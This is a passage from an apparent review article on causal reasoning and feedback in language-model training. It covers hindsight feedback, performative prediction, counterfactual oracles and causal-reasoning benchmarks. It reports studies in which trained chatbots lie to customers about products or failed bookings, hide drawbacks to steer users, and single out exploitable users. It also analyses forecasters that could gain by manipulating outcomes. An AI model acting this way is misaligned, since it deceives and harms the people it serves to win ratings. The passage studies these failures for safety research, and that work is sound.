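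Neither version was best in every test. On film reviews with a misleading link between topic and sentiment, the language model classified sentiment correctly about 74% of the time with the ordinary reward model, 88% with the first version and 59% with the second. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy to well over 90%.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead strengthens the influence of a wanted feature. It scores how well a response matches the prompt's intention by trying to predict the prompt from the response, and uses this score when training the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.6% with a 9-billion-parameter model.

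All these methods require a decision about which features should count. Raters may like long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. A perfect randomized experiment would then correctly find that length causes them to prefer an answer. Calling this effect "spurious" is a judgment about what the reward should be, and no preference data can settle it. Crome uses a language model to make that judgment.

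An earlier paper, *Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), used causal terms in another sense, treating fine-tuning itself as an intervention on the language model. Its "interventional feedback" was the difference in reward between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs for the same prompt, and the method gave more weight to training examples where this difference was large. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, one measure of toxicity was 0.049 with this method and 0.083 with ordinary PPO. This feedback measures how training changes the model's rewards rather than how its answers affect people.

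### Learning from explanations

If a rater says she chose an answer because its dates were right, she has separated accuracy from length as a reason for her choice, without anyone editing the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting such reasons to find out what raters want. But these reasons are limited by how well raters understand their own choices, and a rater may not know that length swayed her.

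*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on agents that learned from rewards for their own actions. In versions of the game described earlier, with and without the magic wand, the agents had to pick up the object that was unique in some feature. A program wrote the explanations, so the results show what good explanations could contribute rather than how well people explain.

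In the simplest task, the agent was in a room with four objects and had to choose the one with a unique colour, texture, position, or shape or size. Before it chose, an explanation described the relevant properties of the object in front of it. Afterwards, another explained why the choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these sentences but never received them as input, so it didn't need them in the test. Agents trained this way solved the task over 90% of the time. Without explanations, agents learned only part of the two-dimensional version and stayed near chance in the three-dimensional one. The two-dimensional agents also learned to reconstruct the images they saw, which contain far more information than a sentence, but this was not enough without explanations.

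In the version with the wand, the agent had three trials to find out which of three features mattered. In the fourth trial, it had no wand, a different object was unique in each feature, and the right choice was worth ten times as much as before.

Some of the experiments took two steps. With two red objects and two blue ones, no colour is unique. If the agent turns one red object blue, the other red object becomes the odd one out, and the agent has to pick it up. A reward then shows that colour matters in this episode.

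Agents trained only on rewards never learned the task, while agents that also predicted explanations succeeded at both the easy and hard experiments. An agent had to identify the feature from its experiments to predict an explanation that named it, so the explanations probably taught the agent what to look for and remember.

Lampinen and colleagues found that predicting explanations helped more than reading them. This may be relevant to language models, which usually get feedback as text to read. *LANPO* (2025) studies written feedback in reinforcement learning for language models. Feedback given at the time of use improved the models' answers. During training, though, feedback on the same problem could reveal the answer, and accuracy then rose sharply in training but not on test problems. Simply giving the model feedback from other problems didn't work well either.

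*LANPO* doesn't test causal explanations, but feedback that leaks the answer would affect them too. A model that reads "the drug did not help, because severe cases received it more often" before answering only has to repeat the conclusion. A model that must predict the explanation from the patient records has to find the confounder. Developers could test whether the content of the explanations matters by training a second model on the same explanations after shuffling them between cases.

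### Why feedback before the outcome rewards false hopes

A customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and her guess depends partly on what the chatbot told her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making customers too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

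Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one in the shop doesn't have it. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. If a chatbot answers her honestly, she buys nothing, but if it falsely says that the television has 8K, she buys it.

| | Honest answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| What she expects when she rates the conversation | 0 | 1 |
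| What happens | 0 | −1 |

If her rating reflects what she expects, the false answer wins. If it reflects what happens, the honest answer wins. The difference comes from whose beliefs enter the calculation:

Foresight value = expected utility under the evaluator's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = expected utility under the world model's beliefs

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the evaluator's beliefs, but this can't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

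The simulation can help even if it contains errors. If it wrongly reports a suitable television 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot said, the false answer has an average value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the honest answer still scores higher. The same holds for any error rate below 50%. But if the simulator reported a suitable television whenever the chatbot claimed there was one, lying would again score higher. The protection is also incomplete because the evaluator still remembers the conversation, and the chatbot's pleasant manner may affect her rating whatever the outcome.

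### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated advice services, for shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had a requirement and a choice of three options. The chatbot saw a table with each option's price and eight features, which it could describe truthfully or not. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave feedback by comparing two conversations. The researchers trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 of these comparisons per service.

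Under "partial hindsight", the customer learned only about the option she had chosen. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
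|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. The problem was worse with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO kept generating new answers and so had more chances to find claims that the judge rated highly. With hindsight feedback, the advice was useful on average, but its true utility of 0.18 was far below the 1 that a customer gets from the cheapest suitable option. True utility under PPO was still positive, at 0.12, when the untrained Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter model.

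The method also failed in one case, where a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got the racks she needed, so nothing in the outcome revealed the mistake. To realize she had overpaid, she would have needed the counterfactual, that the $770 model would also have given her the racks. A simulation can show the results of every option, as "oracle hindsight" did in some of the tests, but real customers rarely find out what the other options would have given them.

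In these experiments, the outcome also depended on facts already in the chatbot's table, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. A program that checked the chatbot's claims against the table might have produced much of the same improvement, but the study had no such control. Results on other benchmarks fit the idea that the models mainly learned honesty. After training only on shopping, Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of hallucination tests was 0.50 with hindsight feedback and 0.43 with immediate feedback, compared with 0.44 before training.

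### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the shopping chatbots in ten scenarios. They randomly assigned half to a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half to one trained on partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. The chatbots' replies had been generated in advance. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

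| | Immediate-feedback model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two models. The first rating correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight model (p = 0.0005), but not for the other model (p = 0.47). Participants did not buy or live with any real products, so this is evidence about how people react to being told an outcome rather than to its lasting effects.

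In this study, people evaluated the finished models, but the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate check, Llama's preference matched the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, a true agreement rate as low as 74% would still produce a perfect result about one time in twenty.

### Pleasing a judge and foreseeing consequences

A reward model can respond to the right features without having any information about what people do with an answer. The experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar and by Srivastava and colleagues measured only whether reward models ranked answers correctly. Wang and colleagues measured what a trained policy wrote. Liang and colleagues measured how customers fared after taking a policy's advice, but they didn't ask the policy to predict what a customer would do or how a purchase would turn out. In their test, a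 chatbot could score well by reading out the table correctly. The agents in the wand game did have to use the results of their own actions, but their world had only four objects.

To separate honesty from foresight, one could use a case where two truthful answers lead to different actions. Suppose a customer tends to buy the first product mentioned. A policy that understands this would mention the suitable one first, whereas a merely honest policy might mention it last. (The same knowledge would help a policy manipulate her.)

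A policy could learn such effects from records of what it said, what the person did and what happened later, provided that chance decided some of what it said. Imagine that a coin flip determines whether a shop's chatbot recommends a television confidently or adds a warning about its size. Each version goes to 500 customers:

| | Bought | Kept it | Returned it | No purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
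| Confident | 400 | 280 | 120 | 100 |
| With warning | 250 | 225 | 25 | 250 |

If we score a kept television as 1, a return as −1 and no purchase as 0, the confident version averages 0.32 and the version with the warning averages 0.40. Because a coin flip chose the version, this difference is the effect of the warning. Ratings at the end of the conversation could easily have favoured the confident version.

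The shop also needs to record what customers did. Looking only at returns makes the warning seem better than it is, because it also led to 55 fewer customers having a television they wanted to keep. Comparing return rates among buyers (30% and 10%) would be misleading too, because the warning changed who bought. The coin flip shows the effect of the chatbot's words but not of buying the television, because customers decided for themselves whether to buy. Some who ignored the recommendation may have had good reasons that the shop didn't record.

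A model could train on these records by predicting the customer's action and then the outcome. Asking people which of two predicted outcomes is more plausible may be a poor substitute. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with a model that already gives accurate probabilities for a finite set of outcomes. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occur in the situation, while training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. The comparison training therefore made the model overestimate danger and hold back safe actions.

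Training on comparisons could turn a judge's occasional mistakes into probabilities of events. Suppose one outcome is certain and four others are impossible, and a judge picks the certain one over each of the others 90% of the time. If training treats these choices as odds of 9 to 1, the certain outcome gets a probability of 9/13, or 69%, and the impossible ones share the other 31%. A training formula that accounts for the judge's behaviour can avoid this, and in the study one such formula also kept the shift to at most 1.4 points.

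Outcomes that arrive late are harder to collect. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses simulated businesses, where researchers can replay the same situation with a different decision. The records still need careful interpretation because, for example, a product's sales understate demand when it is out of stock. An open model's average return rose by $959, before any training on the consequences, when formulas to correct for this and advice about wholesalers were added to its instructions.

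Simulated outcomes avoid the wait for real ones, but an initially accurate simulator may not stay accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a fixed model predicts how well another model's proposals will work. The predictions were useful early in training but became less reliable as the proposing model changed. A shop that trained its chatbot on simulated customers would face the same risk once the chatbot began giving replies that no customer in the records had heard. The shop would need to keep testing some of these new replies on real customers and use the results to correct the simulator.

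## Whether a model should learn that its predictions change outcomes

A chatbot trained on what customers did after reading its replies can learn how its words influence people. Researchers disagree about whether a model should learn this. Some want a model that foresees the effects of its advice, because advice given without foresight can do harm. Others want a model that has no incentive to make its predictions come true, and they point out that rewarding accuracy can create that incentive.

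### A forecast that changes the bank's chances

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. In the paper's example, a lender predicts that an applicant may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will fail this week. Some readers withdraw their money, so the real probability becomes

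f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A forecast of 0.2 produces a real chance of 0.26. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.5, which makes it the fixed point of f. Now score the forecast by its squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)²

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the bank's outcome is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability.

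| Forecast | Real chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst score. A forecast of 0 is wrong by ten percentage points, but it scores better because it calms depositors, which leaves little uncertainty about the outcome. A forecast of 1 scores equally well because it causes a panic, which also makes the outcome easier to predict.

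Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the outcomes it produces, and "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower error when each is scored on the outcomes it produces. Here a forecast of 0.5 is stable, while forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal. The log loss used to train language models gives a similar result. The loss is infinite for a forecast of exactly 0 if the bank fails, but a forecast of about 0.04 has a lower expected loss than 0.5 (0.46 against 0.69), even though the real chance of failure would then be 0.13.

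### Why an adviser needs foresight

Many predictions are useful because people act to stop them coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of estimating a patient's risk of an illness to help prevent it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, mention a collision alarm, which works well if drivers brake and avoid the crash. They also cite a model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk from pneumonia because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Treating these patients less because of this prediction would have endangered them.

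A model's predictions can change outcomes even if the model ignores that effect. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose depositors react to a newspaper's forecast of the bank's failure so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the failure rate that the last one produced. Its forecasts drift down to 10% if it starts at 55% and up to 90% if it starts at 65%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the first one determines whether the bank will probably survive. An adviser that understood the depositors could at least tell the newspaper that it could choose between accurate forecasts.

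Retraining on recent results doesn't always lead to a good score either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that it can converge on the stable point with the highest error. This would happen for the first bank, where retraining leads to 0.5.

Foresight also doesn't require the adviser to have a goal of its own. Kim and Perdomo (2022) prove in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that, when predictions affect only the outcome, a single predictor can support the best decisions for many competing objectives. The user can then supply the objective.

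### Why rewarding accuracy is risky

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error and log loss are both proper, but the usual guarantee assumes that the forecast can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956.

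Oesterheld and colleagues prove that without it, every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases, even when there is only one honest forecast. They also show that if the way people react is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, setting aside forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely.

A slightly weaker bank shows why. Suppose its chance of failing is 0.15 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast. The honest forecast is then 0.75, with an expected error of 0.1875. Raising the forecast to 0.76 makes the real chance 0.758. The mismatch adds only 0.002², or 0.000004, to the error, but the outcome is now less uncertain, so the total error falls to 0.1834. The error keeps falling as the forecast rises, reaching 0.05 at a forecast of 1, where the bank fails 95% of the time.

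A forecaster that tried only to maximize its score would therefore ruin this bank, because a near-certain failure is easy to predict. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such manipulation could make the world more predictable in ways that harm people.

The errors can be substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, and the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities in Euclidean distance. For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that keep the error as small as desired. To keep it below 0.01 when people react as strongly as the depositors do, however, their rule would make accuracy near a probability of 2/3 count about 12,000 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

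One might instead ask for a separate forecast for each action people could take. This removes the original problem, since each forecast already assumes a reaction, but it can reward false forecasts. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If a predictor reports both figures correctly, the doctor chooses A, and the expected log score is −0.69. If it reports that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, so the false figure for A is never tested. The expected score improves to −0.56 because B's results are easier to predict.

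Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against one another, giving each its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. Steering the doctor towards a predictable treatment then helps every predictor equally, so the gain cancels out. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, this prevented manipulation and led to better choices for the user. The proof assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities, which would rarely be true in practice.

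### Which training methods reward influence

A score can favour influence without training a model to exert it. Take the first bank at a forecast of 0.4, where the real chance is 0.42. The direction of the next update depends on whether training includes the forecast's effect on depositors. The slope of the expected error is

Outcome held fixed: 2(p − f(p)) = −0.04

Effect on depositors included: 0.6 − 1.2p = +0.12

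Gradient descent moves the forecast against the slope, so the first method raises it towards 0.5 and the second lowers it towards 0. Pretraining and SFT on recorded text work like the first method, since the text doesn't change while the model trains. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures holding the outcome fixed in this way lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts.

Whether reinforcement learning rewards a model for changing outcomes depends on which forecasts people read beforehand. Suppose a model drafts eight forecasts about one bank, nobody publishes them, and the reward compares all eight with what happened. No draft can earn more by changing the outcome. But if a newspaper publishes one forecast for each of many similar banks, and training reinforces those that scored well, it will favour forecasts near 0 and 1, which can earn more by changing the outcome.

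Krueger and colleagues show that the way developers select models can also lead models to influence outcomes. An incentive to do so is present if influence would improve performance, and it is "revealed" if the training method would teach a capable learner to act on it. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, its current error grows, but the first number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. A learner trained with ordinary gradient descent predicted zero for both, as intended.

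The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on the current step to make the next one easier. The loss function was the same, but selection favoured learners that had already benefited from influencing later steps. A company that released several versions of a forecasting model and kept the one with the best record would be selecting in a similar way.

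In a simulated news service, population-based training raised the accuracy of predictions about what users would click, but it also changed users' interests more. One remedy was to rotate learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence benefited the next. This mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Even a method that counts only immediate rewards can learn to choose actions that reduce them. In another test, cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next turn's reward by a full point. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, ignored later rewards in this test, so it should have learned not to cooperate. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the last turn, so cooperation appeared alongside high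 rewards that came from the previous turn's cooperation, and Q-learning credited them to the current action.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to reward accuracy without rewarding influence. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers a question, and then chance decides what happens to the answer:

- Usually, people read it, and the oracle's reward is zero whatever follows.
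- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. This is an "erasure".

If E stands for an erasure, the reward is

R = 1(E) × S(outcome, answer)

where 1(E) is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer can earn points only when nobody has seen it, so it can't earn them by changing what people do. The best strategy is to report what would happen if the answer stayed hidden.

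Training only on erased answers requires many questions. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, a thousand training examples require 100,000 questions, and nobody can use the thousand erased answers. The questions must also have outcomes that a program can check. To learn whether a treatment works, someone has to give the treatment in the erased cases too. Nobody may put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then have to predict the effect of the second one's answer.

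The forecasts are also wrong when publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to the sum of 60% of the forecast and 70% of what the profit would otherwise have been. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

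Suppose the weaker bank has a 30% chance of failing if the newspaper prints nothing. A counterfactual oracle would answer 30%, and printing that answer would raise the chance to 39%. The answer might still be useful as a private warning to a regulator, who needs to know what will happen if nobody steps in. But the regulator couldn't learn from it how depositors would react to a public announcement, which an adviser would have to know.

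*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. No real answers have to be withheld, but the oracle then depends on that model to represent correctly what happens when nobody reads its answers.

### What training on users' reactions teaches

Most chatbots are not scored on forecasts, but some developers train them on users' ratings, which the chatbot's own words can change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this teaches, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, then trained the model on the strongest reactions.

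The experiments used 28 kinds of situation and about 128,000 different openings, with conversations of one or two turns. They covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, for example, the model learned to claim that it had worked, because users tended to give a thumbs down if they heard about the error. (Hindsight feedback should catch this particular lie, since the traveller eventually finds out.)

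The advice conversations involved a longer chain of effects. A user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. So training reinforced replies for what they led users to do. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic, since it assumed harmful choices would feel good.

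The experiments also varied how many users rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users in the therapy chats did so, the model learned to recognize those users from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This still happened when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to discouraging users from travelling. Tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable.

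The results come from simulated users and older models, though the problem also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines newer models, OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, and traces flattery from pretraining to post-training. In the 2024 experiments, general measures of flattery did not detect that models were targeting particular users, so these measures can't show whether newer models would do the same.

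Williams and colleagues did not test whether their models could predict users' reactions. The models learned to get favorable reactions because training sampled varied replies and reinforced the ones users liked. Keeping a model ignorant of its effects on users is therefore poor protection if training rewards those effects.

### Knowing an effect without a reward for producing it

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would keep the two apart. The predictor may forecast what would happen if someone published a given answer, treating publication as an intervention. But training uses a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after release may reward the predictor, update it during that training run or help developers choose between versions. If several forecasts would prove accurate, as at the bank with three fixed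 points, a separate program chooses between them using rules people can inspect.

This would give the adviser's side most of what it wants, since the predictor could tell a regulator what each announcement would do. Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, at any level of training loss, before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The argument is that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training never rewards. But nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the step that turns ordinary text into suitable training data exists only as a list of requirements. The argument also does not cover harm from isolated honest mistakes, and a single mistaken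 forecast could start a bank run.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a related method that still uses rewards, but not for effects that come from changing something delicate, such as the user's preferences. This removes the agent's incentive to change those preferences. A shop's chatbot could earn a reward for finding a television that suits a customer, but not for changing her taste to suit the stock. It might still change her taste by accident, and the developer needs a causal model good enough to separate the two effects.

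A simpler way to teach a model how predictions change outcomes, without rewarding it for changing them, is to score answers that people never read. In a simulation, a newspaper could announce random failure probabilities for banks, sometimes printing nothing, and record which banks fail. A model would then learn to answer questions such as "If the newspaper announces 40%, how likely is the bank to fail?" Because its answers would stay private, it could improve its score only by learning f(p). Publishing random forecasts about real banks would be indefensible, so this method is limited to simulations and harmless subjects.

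It is unclear how a model trained only on past data would behave when its own predictions are published. Hudson warns that it might still start to steer outcomes once it knows that it can. In his simulation, removing the reward for influence made a manipulative model less manipulative, but the model was a small network in an artificial setting.

The weaker bank would make a good test for a language model. After the private training, researchers would ask the model for a forecast and tell it that the newspaper will print the answer. The reply would help to show what it had learned:

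| Published forecast | What it suggests | Real chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | The model allows for its effect and reports honestly | 75% |
| 1 | It steers towards a predictable outcome | 95% |
| 0 | It tries to save the bank | 15% |
| 0.3 | It ignores its effect on readers | 39% |

The researchers would compare this model with two copies, one also rewarded for accurate published forecasts and the other chosen from many copies for its record after publication. All three should first answer the private questions correctly, to confirm that they know the effect. If only the two copies forecast 1, training can teach a model what its predictions do without teaching it to exploit that effect. If the first model also forecasts 1, withholding the reward is not enough to prevent exploitation.

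## Testing causal reasoning by the answers a model gives

To find out whether a model knows what an announcement would do to a bank, researchers can ask it and mark the answer. A right answer is good evidence only if the question rules out easier ways of reaching it. Four of these are common in published tests:

- Recall: a model can answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" from memory.
- Cues in the wording: if most questions containing the word "increase" have the answer "yes", a model can do well by looking for that word.
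- Counterfactual form without abduction: "Only the switch can light this lamp. The switch is on. Would the lamp be lit if the switch were off?" The first sentence already settles this, so there are no hidden facts to infer from the observation.
- A shared generator: if one program writes both the training questions and the test questions, a model can learn the program's habits, even if no question appears twice.

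### What a high score on CLadder shows

CLadder, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a causal graph of yes/no variables, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that puts the problem into words. The ten types of query cover association, intervention and counterfactuals, and every answer is yes or no. Because the generator can produce new questions at any time, a model can't have memorized them all.

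A model can learn patterns in how the questions are generated instead of learning causal reasoning, as *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers generated 9,866 questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on crude features of the text, including its length, three of the probabilities in it, and whether it contained words such as "increase". The classifier got 87% of the answers right.

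Many questions about a treatment's average effect give the probability of the outcome without treatment, then with it, and ask whether treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph. This shortcut gives the wrong answer in the clinic example, where the numbers would be 70% and 58%. Questions about collider bias allow another shortcut, because the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

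Language models learn such patterns quickly. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before any training on CLadder. After 2,000 examples they all scored above 80%, and after 16,000 above 94%, with little difference between a 3-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one.

With time to reason, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%, while GPT-4 from 2023 scored 71.0%. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that newer models have seen CLadder data, which many public repositories contain. As evidence, they report that the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when they deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers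 from always right to almost always wrong.

This is convincing evidence that a high score on CLadder doesn't require causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that current models don't use any. On deterministic counterfactual questions, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. GPT-5.5 scored only 70.1% without time to reason, although using a memorized cue shouldn't take much reasoning. The deletions are also hard to interpret. The remaining probabilities can reveal what the graph looked like, and a model still has to answer yes or no even if it detects that information is missing. A guess based on the story may then beat chance, because in part of CLadder each story's effects always run in the same direction.

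### Fresh news and invented words

One way to prevent recall is to use events that happened after a model's training. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalProbe-2024, which is built from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into questions about the cause or result of an event, each with a short passage as context. Questions in the easy set have one correct option. The hard set adds invented cause-effect pairs as wrong options, and questions in a third set can have one to four correct options.

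Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, scored 99.1% on COPA, a test whose texts date from before 2011. It scored 75.8% on the easy news questions and 69.2% on the hard ones. Chi and colleagues conclude that such models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from training and can't deduce anything new.

The newness of the articles may not explain the drop. The easy and hard sets use the same articles, so the 6.6 points between them must come from how the researchers wrote the questions, and the older tests also differ in format. Claude scored 93.3% on CausalNet, another recent test, which ChatGPT wrote, but 86.1% on e-CARE, whose texts are older. Many of the news questions test whether a reader can find a cause in a passage rather than work out the effect of an intervention. The test also no longer guarantees unseen text, because its articles are from early 2024 and can now be in any new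 model's training data.

Tests that use invented words stay useful for longer. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has 1,200 yes/no questions about events with names like "Ziklo", and the answer to half of them is "yes". A typical question gives a chain of five to nine events, in which X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and asks whether Y would occur without X. Harder types change two events at once, add an observed event, or include a common cause. Most question types have no hidden facts to infer, so they test whether a model can follow a change through a graph more than whether it can do abduction.

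In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 52.8%, and 75.8% when the prompt made it set out the graph first. Clarke and colleagues have since tested newer models with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%. Clarke and colleagues take these scores as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't generalize.

Models that write working software can probably follow a chain of seven events, though, and a misunderstanding of the word "causes" could also produce these scores. In the question forms printed in the paper, X causes V1, but nothing rules out other causes of V1, so a careful reader might answer that Y could still occur. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so this test also has cues in its wording. The near-chance scores therefore show that something goes wrong, but not that the models can't reason about causes.

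A third defence is to draw the whole task at random. According to Clarke and colleagues, CausalARC (2025) samples abstract reasoning tasks from causal models so that no solver can have memorized them. OpenAI's o4-mini had already sometimes produced text in CLadder's style without any prompting.

CaLM, which supplied the test questions in the CauGym study, is the broadest of these benchmarks. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected 126,334 items for 46 tasks, in English and Chinese. The tasks cover Pearl's three levels and causal discovery (working out the causal graph). Items are written in everyday language, symbols or mathematics, so researchers can check whether a model can still do a task when its form changes. The original scores are for 28 models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and are now only of historical interest.

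### Analysing data and choosing experiments

Newer tests give the language model data and tools. In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), each problem has a hidden structural causal model, a table of data drawn from it and a story that describes the graph. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, but unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The language model has to name the variables that an analyst must not adjust for, or say that adjustment can't work or that the data can't determine the effect at all. For some problems, the only correct response is to decline to answer.

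*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets the model collect its own evidence. In the main part, the output of a greenhouse, data centre or other system has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can change about 25 controls. The researchers assign each control's causal role at random, so the model can't rely on knowledge of real greenhouses. A simulation then applies the recommended fix. The model passes only if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the model's account of the causes is mostly correct.

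*WhatIfBench*, from *The Illusion of What If* (2026), instead asks for written answers about the consequences of an imagined change. The table gives recent results for all five tests that have them:

| Test | Task | Scores |
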